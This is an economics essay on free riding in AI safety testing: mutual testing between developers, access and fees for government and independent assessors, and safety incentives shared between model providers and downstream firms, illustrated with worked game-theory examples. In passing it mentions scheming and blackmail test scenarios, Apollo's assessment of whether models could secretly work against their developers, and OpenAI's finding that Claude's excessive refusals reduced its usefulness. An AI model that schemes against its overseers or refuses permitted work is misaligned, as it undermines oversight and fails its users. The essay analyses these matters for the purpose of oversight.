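A report on flaws in OpenAI's model is useful mainly to OpenAI, and Anthropic can refuse to write one unless OpenAI reports on Anthropic's model in return. A company that turns down the swap gets no report, so it isn't free riding.

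A company is tempted to free ride only after both have agreed to test each other's models, when it could get a careful test of its own model and do a token test in return. Suppose a careful test costs the tester $2 million and is worth $5 million to the other company, and that opening a model to a competitor costs its developer $1 million. Suppose also that a token test costs nothing and finds nothing. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with company A's result first.

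| | B tests carefully | B does a token test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 2, 2 | −3, 4 |
| **A does a token test** | 4, −3 | −1, −1 |

In a single round, each does better with a token test whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so they wouldn't sign. But if they expect to test each new generation of models, a company that cheats now can lose the exchange for good. Let *g* be each company's gain from a round of honest exchange and *t* the extra it gets by cheating once. Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth today, allowing for the chance that there won't be a next round. If cheating ends the exchange, honesty pays as long as

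δg/(1 − δ) > t.

The left side is the value today of all future rounds, and the right side is the one-time gain from withholding. Here *g* and *t* are both 2, so δ must be above one half. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and the chance of another round is 80 percent, δ is 0.72 and the future exchange is worth about $5.1 million. This exceeds the $2 million gain from withholding, so both companies have reason to keep sharing. If the chance of another round falls to 50 percent, the future exchange is worth $1.6 million and the arrangement breaks down. A company that expects to pull far ahead of its partner, or to stop selling similar models, is therefore a poor partner for a swap.

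This assumes that cheating is obvious. But a report of no flaws could mean that the model is safe or that the tester made little effort. If δ is 0.72, a company that cheats in every round gains by it unless it has at least a 39 percent chance of being caught each time. Its partner could check for cheating by planting a known flaw in the version of the model it hands over for testing. A tester that keeps missing such flaws either isn't trying or isn't very good, and the partner would want to know in both cases.

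Repeating a swap doesn't make it worthwhile if both companies lose by it each time. If opening an unreleased model costs $3.5 million instead of $1 million, and the test is still worth $5 million, each company loses $0.5 million in every honest round. Both should refuse to sign, and refusing wouldn't be free riding. The public may still lose a lot from their refusal. If each round would also spare outsiders $10 million of harm, the swap ought to happen, but the companies have no reason to count that benefit.

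Companies can free ride, in the usual sense, on whatever their competitors publish. Google could read both 2025 reports and copy their methods without letting anyone else test a Gemini model. Anthropic was also preparing to release several of its tests when it published its report. Publishing a test has a big advantage over a swap, because a competitor can run the test on its own unreleased model without revealing anything. It also has the same disadvantages as publishing any other benchmark.

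Musk's larger scheme would also bring back some free riding. If nine companies all tested each other's models, a full round would take 72 separate tests. Suppose each careful tester has an independent 50 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. Adding an eighth tester to the other seven would raise the chance that someone finds it only from 99.2 to 99.6 percent, so the eighth would have little reason to test carefully. Some of this free riding would be sensible, since eight near-identical tests are unnecessary. But if every company reasons this way about the same model, that model may get no careful test. Assigning two or three testers to each model would cost less and make it clearer who was responsible.

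### Soft tests and hostile tests

Two companies that test each other repeatedly might also agree to go easy on each other. They could enforce the agreement with the same threat that keeps them honest, since each can punish an embarrassing report with one of its own. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could end up certifying each other, which would raise barriers to smaller competitors without making models much safer. According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, similarly suspects that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their position by setting the rules for everyone else.

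The 2025 reports don't read like a deal of this kind. Anthropic said that OpenAI's models would help plan a terrorist attack, and OpenAI said that Claude's refusals made it less useful. Both companies published results that made their own models look bad, although they had exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, which would have given them a chance to soften the wording. But this was a single, highly publicized round, and both could point to newer models that did better. Confidential reports exchanged regularly would be easier to soften without anybody noticing.

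A competitor could also use its tests to make the other company's model look bad, by choosing those on which the model does worst or by publishing a raw score that it knows to be misleading. The 2025 exercise gave both companies opportunities to do this. OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes against the Claude models than against OpenAI's own, and Anthropic's software handicapped OpenAI's models. Each company disclosed the problem and warned readers against exact comparisons. Some of the bias also favored the other company's models, because companies tend to build tests around their own models' faults. OpenAI had developed its scheming scenarios mostly against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind.

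The temptation would be stronger before a release. In Musk's scheme, a company that found an unresolved flaw could raise the alarm in public. If, for example, the alarm delayed a competitor's launch by two weeks and brought the company $10 million of extra business, it would gain that money even if the alarm was false. Requiring the company to give the developer the full test and enough time to repeat it before going public would stop the crudest false alarms. If the two still disagreed, an independent assessor or a common standards body could run the test again. The two companies would also have to agree in advance how long the developer could keep a warning private, because a developer that is about to launch has an incentive to keep disputing it.

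## Access and pay for government and independent testers

Developers have been more willing to open unreleased models to government testing institutes and independent assessors than to competitors. These testers have no product to improve, so a developer risks less by giving them access. But they need some things that only the developer can supply.

### What a tester needs from a developer

A tester needs early access to the model, ideally with the safeguards off, and information such as how the developer trained the model and what in-house tests found. It also needs money for staff and computing power. Donors or taxpayers can provide the money, but only the developer can provide the access and information.

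METR (2026) reports that, for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw reasoning that the model writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up its coding software. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

Developers often benefit a good deal from having their models tested. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate a user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Testing also brings credibility. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked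 OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. A testing agreement doesn't guarantee a good rating, though, since the same index gave xAI a failing grade two months after the company signed one with CAISI.

Testing also benefits other developers and the public. One of the attacks on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and any company building agents could check for the same combination once it knew of it. OpenAI published some of what it had learned about evaluation methods in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The public learns about risks it couldn't see from outside. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

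That report also shows why inside information is harder to get than access. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Free riding can discourage developers from disclosing inside information without discouraging them from giving testers early access. Suppose early access costs a developer $3 million and brings it $4 million worth of advice and credibility. The developer will give access whatever its competitors do. Suppose disclosing inside information costs another $5 million and is worth $1 million to the developer, $1 million to each of five competitors and $3 million to the public. The total benefit is $9 million, but a developer that discloses alone loses $4 million, so it keeps the information to itself.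 If a rule made all six developers disclose, each would pay $5 million and get $6 million in benefits.

### What the government agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. Staff from across the government can take part, some work can happen in classified settings, and a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce collects feedback. NIST wants the agreements to help the government understand international competition in AI, so it is unlikely to publish everything it learns.

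The five companies named in May did not include Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Meta did, however, join Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement, but testers working this way must wait for a model's release and get no inside information.

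Microsoft made a separate agreement with UK AISI in May, covering research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security needs expertise that only governments have, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If so, Microsoft gets testing it couldn't get elsewhere, and would have reason to sign even if no other company did.

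The British agreements are voluntary. Peter Kyle, then technology minister, said in February 2025 that the government would make them mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Parliament was still discussing the idea in July 2026.

### Whether American access is still voluntary

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be enough for the UK institute's standard round of tests, and perhaps for its most extensive one. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still be following the framework.

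The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the law and national security publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

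A developer can be legally free to refuse and still find refusal too risky. Suppose waiting 30 days would cost it $20 million, and refusing would carry a 10 percent chance of an order that takes the model off the market and costs $300 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer agrees to wait even though the law doesn't require it. Officials don't need to make a threat, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

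This kind of pressure can reduce free riding, since a developer can no longer safely leave testing to others, but it is a poor substitute for a published rule. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. A developer therefore can't be sure that its competitors face the same demands, and a company that complies may be the only one losing a month of sales.

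### Which taxpayers pay

Taxes are a crude but effective remedy for free riding within a country, because residents have to pay whether or not they would have given voluntarily. There is no world government to tax countries for testing. When Britain's AISI finds a flaw in an OpenAI model and OpenAI repairs it, users in Brazil and Japan are safer too. Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's people, so if the benefit is spread evenly, over 99 percent of it goes abroad.

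Britain's AISI has far more money than the American CAISI. CAISI's budget looks small for the country that is home to most frontier developers, though it leaves out staff from other agencies. This differs from what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO, where the largest ally carried the heaviest burden. Britain presumably pays partly for benefits it doesn't share, such as early warning of dangerous capabilities and some influence over companies it can't easily regulate.

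Taxpayers are also helping the developers, since OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay somebody to look for the weaknesses that AISI reported, or go without the reports.

Countries without a large institute benefit from the repairs but not from classified findings. They may also be unable to get access to models, and if so, their small contribution isn't free riding. It wouldn't make much sense for thirty governments to run the same test on the same model, so they could instead pay for part of somebody else's work, as the European Union does through a technical assistance contract between its AI Office and METR.

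The institutes also work together through a group now called the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore later led an exercise in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and French, with members from several countries. An institute in Nairobi can judge an answer in Kiswahili better than one in London can, so smaller members contributed something the larger ones lacked. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so Meta didn't have to give the network early access. The exercises are better evidence that governments will share methods than that they will share access to unreleased models.

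Public money can also disappear. In early 2025 a White House memo suggested that federal agencies consider firing employees still in their probation period, which would have removed nearly the whole staff of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute was spared, but any country that relied on American testing would have had no say in the decision. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute should get more money, because measuring catastrophic risk is plainly a government function.

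### Assessors inside the developer

Independent assessors have usually worked under restrictive contracts. OpenAI published extracts from some of them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors had to get written approval before publishing, and anything they discovered using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed their work to protect confidentiality and check facts.

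In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day that included "employee-like access". Anthropic's offer drew one from its main competitor, which is the opposite of crowding out. The agreements that followed were rather different from each other.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR came first. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also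 encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only assessor on these terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Assessors in a middle tier, which get more information than SecureBio but less than METR, will be able to publish without approval.

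OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The table sets them beside Anthropic's, using the terms that the companies and assessors published.

| Assessor and developer | What the assessor examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may speak to |
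| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. According to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in the same post, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms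 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

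Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whichever account is correct, the firings give researchers a reason not to share concerns with evaluators such as Apollo.

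By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run of this type, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The public would at least learn from such a report that the access was too narrow, which might have stayed secret under the older contracts.

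Developers have some reason to be careful about giving testers access. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an assessor holding several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

OpenAI's narrower terms might also reflect how companies get public credit for outside testing. Most customers and legislators can see that a company has hired outside assessors, but few will read the clauses about Slack and redactions. If four narrow agreements bring as much credit as one that gives deep access, a developer gets little extra credit for opening its records. The dispute with Apollo may change that by drawing press coverage to the clauses.

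Testers need access, information and staff time together, so even generous access is of limited use without enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks, and Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's.

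### Fees from the tested developer

Developers can easily afford to pay assessors. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, but the result may affect whether the assessor gets another contract.

Suppose an assessor makes $2 million from each contract, and a severe report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90 to 50 percent. The severe report therefore has an expected cost of $0.8 million. A lenient report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed and destroying the assessor's $10 million business, an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the assessor does better by being lenient. If it had more clients and a business worth $20 million, the expected loss from leniency would be $1 million, and it would do better by reporting honestly.

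Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about this dependence because many assessors are small. Assessors' staff may also own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that suit management. Being large doesn't fully protect an assessor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had many clients besides Enron and still overlooked signs of fraud there.

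Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico. Goodfire's position as an assessor for OpenAI is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it is independent, but an assessor has an unusual incentive to please a client that might buy it.

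### Donations and self-funded tests

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. UK AISI also funds it, so British taxpayers help pay for an American non-profit to examine American companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that it once allowed donations from individual employees of AI companies within limits. It now refuses gifts made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees.

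METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, almost six times what the AI Safety Fund raised in total. So donations can work, at least for a famous assessor at a time of public alarm, despite the usual prediction that an assessor funded this way will be short of money because each donor can rely on the others to give. Less well-known groups may not do as well, and even METR has to compete with the salaries developers offer. Barnes said that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree.

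An assessor that refuses fees can still depend on developers in other ways. METR uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text in which developers charge for their models. More importantly, it needs permission to test models before release. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three were of Chinese models. If one of those two companies fell out with METR, a donor could pay for the tokens but couldn't restore the access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided for this sort of reason.

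In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, tried another approach by launching the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of safety tests that it runs at its own expense. Anyone can use the results, including customers choosing a model and developers that paid nothing. No tested company can threaten to withhold a fee, but Gray Swan may gain customers by showing that models are dangerous, or may not want to offend a developer it hopes to work for. It can also stop updating the tracker if the publicity no longer justifies the expense. The tracker tests models that are already on sale, which requires much less help from their developers than the work Apollo is trying to do at OpenAI.

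### Paying through a pool

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common account and someone else chooses the assessor. In the example above, the assessor would then no longer lose its next contract for writing a severe report, and would have no reason to be lenient.

Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from TÜV, the German inspection organisation. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs set up to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The inspected firms paid, but no single firm employed the inspector. As the insurer, the association stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. Owners also had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because an exploding boiler would wreck their own breweries. By contrast, an AI developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon may suffer much less than the victims.

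A voluntary pool would have the same problem as the AI Safety Fund, since each developer would prefer that the others pay into it. Assessors paid from the pool could also be too lenient with all its members, who would share an interest in mild reports even though none could dismiss an assessor alone. Having outsiders appoint the assessors would help with this second problem. Who appoints assessors matters at least as much as who pays them, because Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, even though METR refuses fees.

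## Safety work shared between model providers and the firms that build on them

Most companies that sell AI products didn't train the model inside them. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, may run on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that supplies a model is a provider, and the companies that build on it are downstream firms. If the provider trains its model not to give bad legal advice, every downstream firm gets a safer model. Each firm may therefore wait for the provider, or for another customer, to pay for the training.

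A model provider's safety work is a club good because the provider can refuse to serve firms that don't pay for access. This prevents customers from free riding on the model itself, but they can still free ride on extra safety work that another customer persuaded the provider to do.

### A few providers, many products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. It found no published results from in-house safety tests for 25 of the 30, though some of the companies behind them may have tested their agents without publishing anything. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents mostly left the safeguards to those businesses.

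In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Among 1,204 companies connected through AI models, the best-connected tenth had about 85 percent of the relationships. The search started from 36 large providers, which makes providers look more central than they are. Even so, both studies indicate that a fix to one popular model would reach many products.

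### Who pays in Tsoy's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider and several competing downstream firms. They move in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, *n*.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do for its own product, *k*.
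4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's safety level is

x = k + n^ρ,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's own task. The untrained starting point is n = 1, so the provider pays only for n − 1. The firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/x^β, where a is the cost that no training can remove, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β is how quickly training reduces it. Accidents here are things like toxic answers or unqualified advice. The firms bear all the accident costs and the provider bears none, so the provider invests only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

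Each firm has a target safety level, at which one more unit of training costs as much as it saves. If the provider's work falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference; otherwise it does nothing. Extra work by the provider therefore crowds out work by the firms, much as in a voluntary fund, but it never lowers the safety level.

Suppose eight firms sell to different customers, ρ is one half, and a unit of training costs $1 million, whoever does it. Accidents cost each firm $25 million divided by its safety level, so its target is a safety level of 5. The provider has enough bargaining power to collect half of what its work saves the firms. Spending is in millions of dollars.

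| Provider's training, n | Each firm's training, k | Provider spends | Eight firms spend | Total | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 27 | 5 |
| 16 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 5 |

Going from 1 to 4 costs the provider $3 million and saves the firms $8 million, and the provider collects $4 million of that saving through higher fees. Going from 4 to 16 costs the provider another $12 million and saves the firms $16 million, but the provider collects only $8 million. The provider therefore stops at 4, although 16 would be best for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, with equal training costs and flat fees, the provider chooses (mφρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) and the best level for the industry is (mρ)^(1/(1−ρ)), where m is the number of firms and φ is the provider's share of the gains.

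After paying the higher fees, the eight firms would gain $8 million from the move to 16, or $1 million each, while the provider would lose $4 million. If each firm gave the provider an extra $0.6 million, everyone would be better off. But no firm would pay the whole $4 million to gain $1 million, and each would prefer that the other seven paid. Under Olson's condition, a firm would pay alone only if it received more than half of the firms' total gain. The timing makes this worse, because the provider has already spent the money when the firms bargain and can't threaten to take the training back.

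In this example, the provider's low investment wastes $4 million but doesn't make any product less safe, because the firms make up the difference. Safety can suffer when the provider does so much that the firms do nothing, because the provider's investment alone then determines how safe the products are. The firms are more likely to do nothing as their number grows, because each new customer adds to the provider's reward for investing.

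Competition between the firms raises safety because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With eight firms selling fairly similar products (halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, and β = 1), each firm's target is about 1.8 times the level that would maximise their joint profit. In the racing story, competition makes companies skimp on safety, but here a firm pays for its own accidents and safety work doesn't delay its launch. However, additional competitors also reduce each firm's profit and therefore its target.

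If the provider charges those eight competitors by the token instead of a flat fee, its investment falls from 4 to about 2.7. A higher price per token makes each sale cost the firms more, so the provider can't collect as much of what its work is worth to them.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which downstream firms have much less commercial reason to prevent.

### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

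Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider and one specialist firm that adapts its model. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to share revenue, the provider brings the model to safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. With an even split and all the other constants set to 1, their profits are

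provider: ½s₁ − s₀²

specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)².

Without regulation, each adds 0.25. The table compares this with four sets of minimums, keeping the even split throughout.

| Minimum safety level | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
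| Provider 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Provider 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting a minimum of 0.4 for the specialist lowers the level the product reaches from 0.5 to 0.4, because the provider can stop work knowing that the specialist must still meet the minimum. The provider loses a little revenue but saves all its costs, so it comes out slightly ahead. The specialist complies because a small profit is better than none. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by stopping work.

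A minimum at or above the level that the companies would reach without regulation can't backfire. But if it applies only to the specialist, the provider does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes nearly all the gain. Minimums on both companies work better, because each then earns 0.25 instead of 0.19 and the product is twice as safe. A promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the provider had done its extra work, the specialist would earn more by adding only its usual 0.25. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this role may explain why some companies ask for it.

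Tsoy finds that a minimum does not backfire, even when it applies only to downstream firms. The results probably differ because of how the provider is paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider's revenue depends only on the final safety level, so once a minimum fixes that level, its own work earns it nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider and the firm bargain after the provider has done its work, and the firm pays more for an AI model that saves it the expense of complying. A regulator considering a minimum for downstream firms should therefore first find out whether those firms pay more for safer models. A minimum on the provider avoids the problem in both models, unless it is so strict that the provider leaves the market.

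### If the provider also pays for accidents

Model providers do face lawsuits. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that eight other states had sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and that private plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits over a single mass shooting. But these cases concern OpenAI's own tests and product, so we can learn little from them about whether OpenAI would have to pay if a travel agency's chatbot built on its model went wrong.

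European law comes closer to that case. A new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it treats software as a product and makes providers of AI systems strictly liable for defects, as manufacturers are. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* explains that the maker of a component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, and that a firm that substantially modifies a product can take on a manufacturer's liability. A customer harmed by the chatbot might therefore be able to claim against both the travel agency and the company that trained the model.

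In an appendix, Tsoy shows that moving part of the existing accident costs to the provider changes only the fees. The provider charges firms more to cover its new costs, and everyone does the same safety work as before. New penalties on top of the existing costs raise safety, provided training can prevent most of the accidents. In the example with eight firms, doubling the avoidable accident costs would raise each firm's target from 5 to about 7. The provider would still stop at 4, and the firms would do all the additional work.

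That result assumes that the provider and each firm can write the firm's safety work into their contract, which is often unrealistic. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's, neither the platform's owner nor the business can fully see what the other has contributed.

Suppose instead that the fees are already fixed, the contract doesn't cover safety work, and a law moves half the accident costs to the provider. Each firm then loses only $12.5 million divided by its safety level, so its target falls to about 3.5. If the provider did some of the work, the firms would do less, and raising safety above the firms' target would cost the provider more than it saved. So the provider does no safety work, and the safety level falls from 5 to about 3.5.

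*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the economics of accident law that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that bears no liability will do too little. The example shows that making each party pay a fraction of the cost of the harm can also fail, a problem that Varian's negligence rule avoids. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing liability by control, so that a company answers for failures in the parts of the system it controls. This would require establishing which part failed.

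In Laufer and colleagues' model, accident costs make the provider less willing to stop work. Suppose each unit of safety also spares the provider a loss of 0.1. Without a minimum, the provider now reaches a safety level of 0.3 and the specialist 0.55. A regulator's minimum just below 0.4 no longer makes the product less safe, but one between 0.4 and 0.55, such as 0.45, still does.

### Passing test results down the chain

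In both models, a downstream firm knows how safe the provider's model is before it decides how much safety work to do itself. In the example with eight firms, the provider's work is worth 2 units of safety and each firm adds 3. A firm that wrongly assumes the provider's work is worth only 1 unit adds 4, so it spends an extra $1 million to cut its expected accident costs by about $0.8 million. A firm that wrongly assumes the provider's work is worth 4 units adds only 1, which saves $2 million on training but raises its expected accident costs from $5 million to $8.3 million.

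Test results also affect what the provider can charge. A firm won't pay extra for safety work it can't see, so a provider with good results has a commercial reason to share them with customers. But a provider with bad results has a reason to withhold them, particularly if written warnings could be used against it in court, as warnings from a competitor could.

Sharing results prevents expensive mistakes, but it wouldn't solve either of the incentive problems, because somebody still has to pay for the missing work. Tsoy's provider stops at 4 even though every firm can see exactly what it did, and Laufer and colleagues' specialist knows that the provider has done nothing.

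In practice, downstream firms often know much less than this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users may not know about failures that upstream companies have already identified. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give certain information to the firms that build on those models.

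Even complete test results for the original model can be misleading. A firm that retrains a model to suit its business can unintentionally weaken the safeguards, according to Williams and colleagues. Neither economic model allows for this, because in both a firm's work can only add to the provider's. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers may get false assurance from tests of the model alone, since an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools it can use and how much it does without asking. A bank that connects a well-tested model to its payment system still has to test the combination.

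Firms can also report their findings to the provider. Such reports matter because, as Hopkins and Klyman (2025) find in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, AI supply chains lack the usual arrangements for isolating and correcting failures. Suppose one of the eight firms finds a flaw that each could work around for $1 million, or that the provider could repair for everyone for $3 million. Reporting it would save the industry up to $5 million. But if the firm has already paid for its own workaround, its report would mostly help the other seven, and it may prefer not to report the flaw if they are its competitors.

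## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

No one can test the theory of free riding directly on AI companies, because they publish too little about what they contribute. Economists have tested parts of the theory in experiments where students play games for money. The chemical and nuclear industries have also spent decades trying to get their member companies to take safety seriously for each other's sake.

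### Tokens in a common pot

In a public-goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides privately how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, including those who put in nothing. Players then exchange their tokens for cash.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave each student in a group of four 20 tokens per round to keep or put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, or 1.6 in total, while a kept token was worth 1 to its owner. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each player ends up with 32. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

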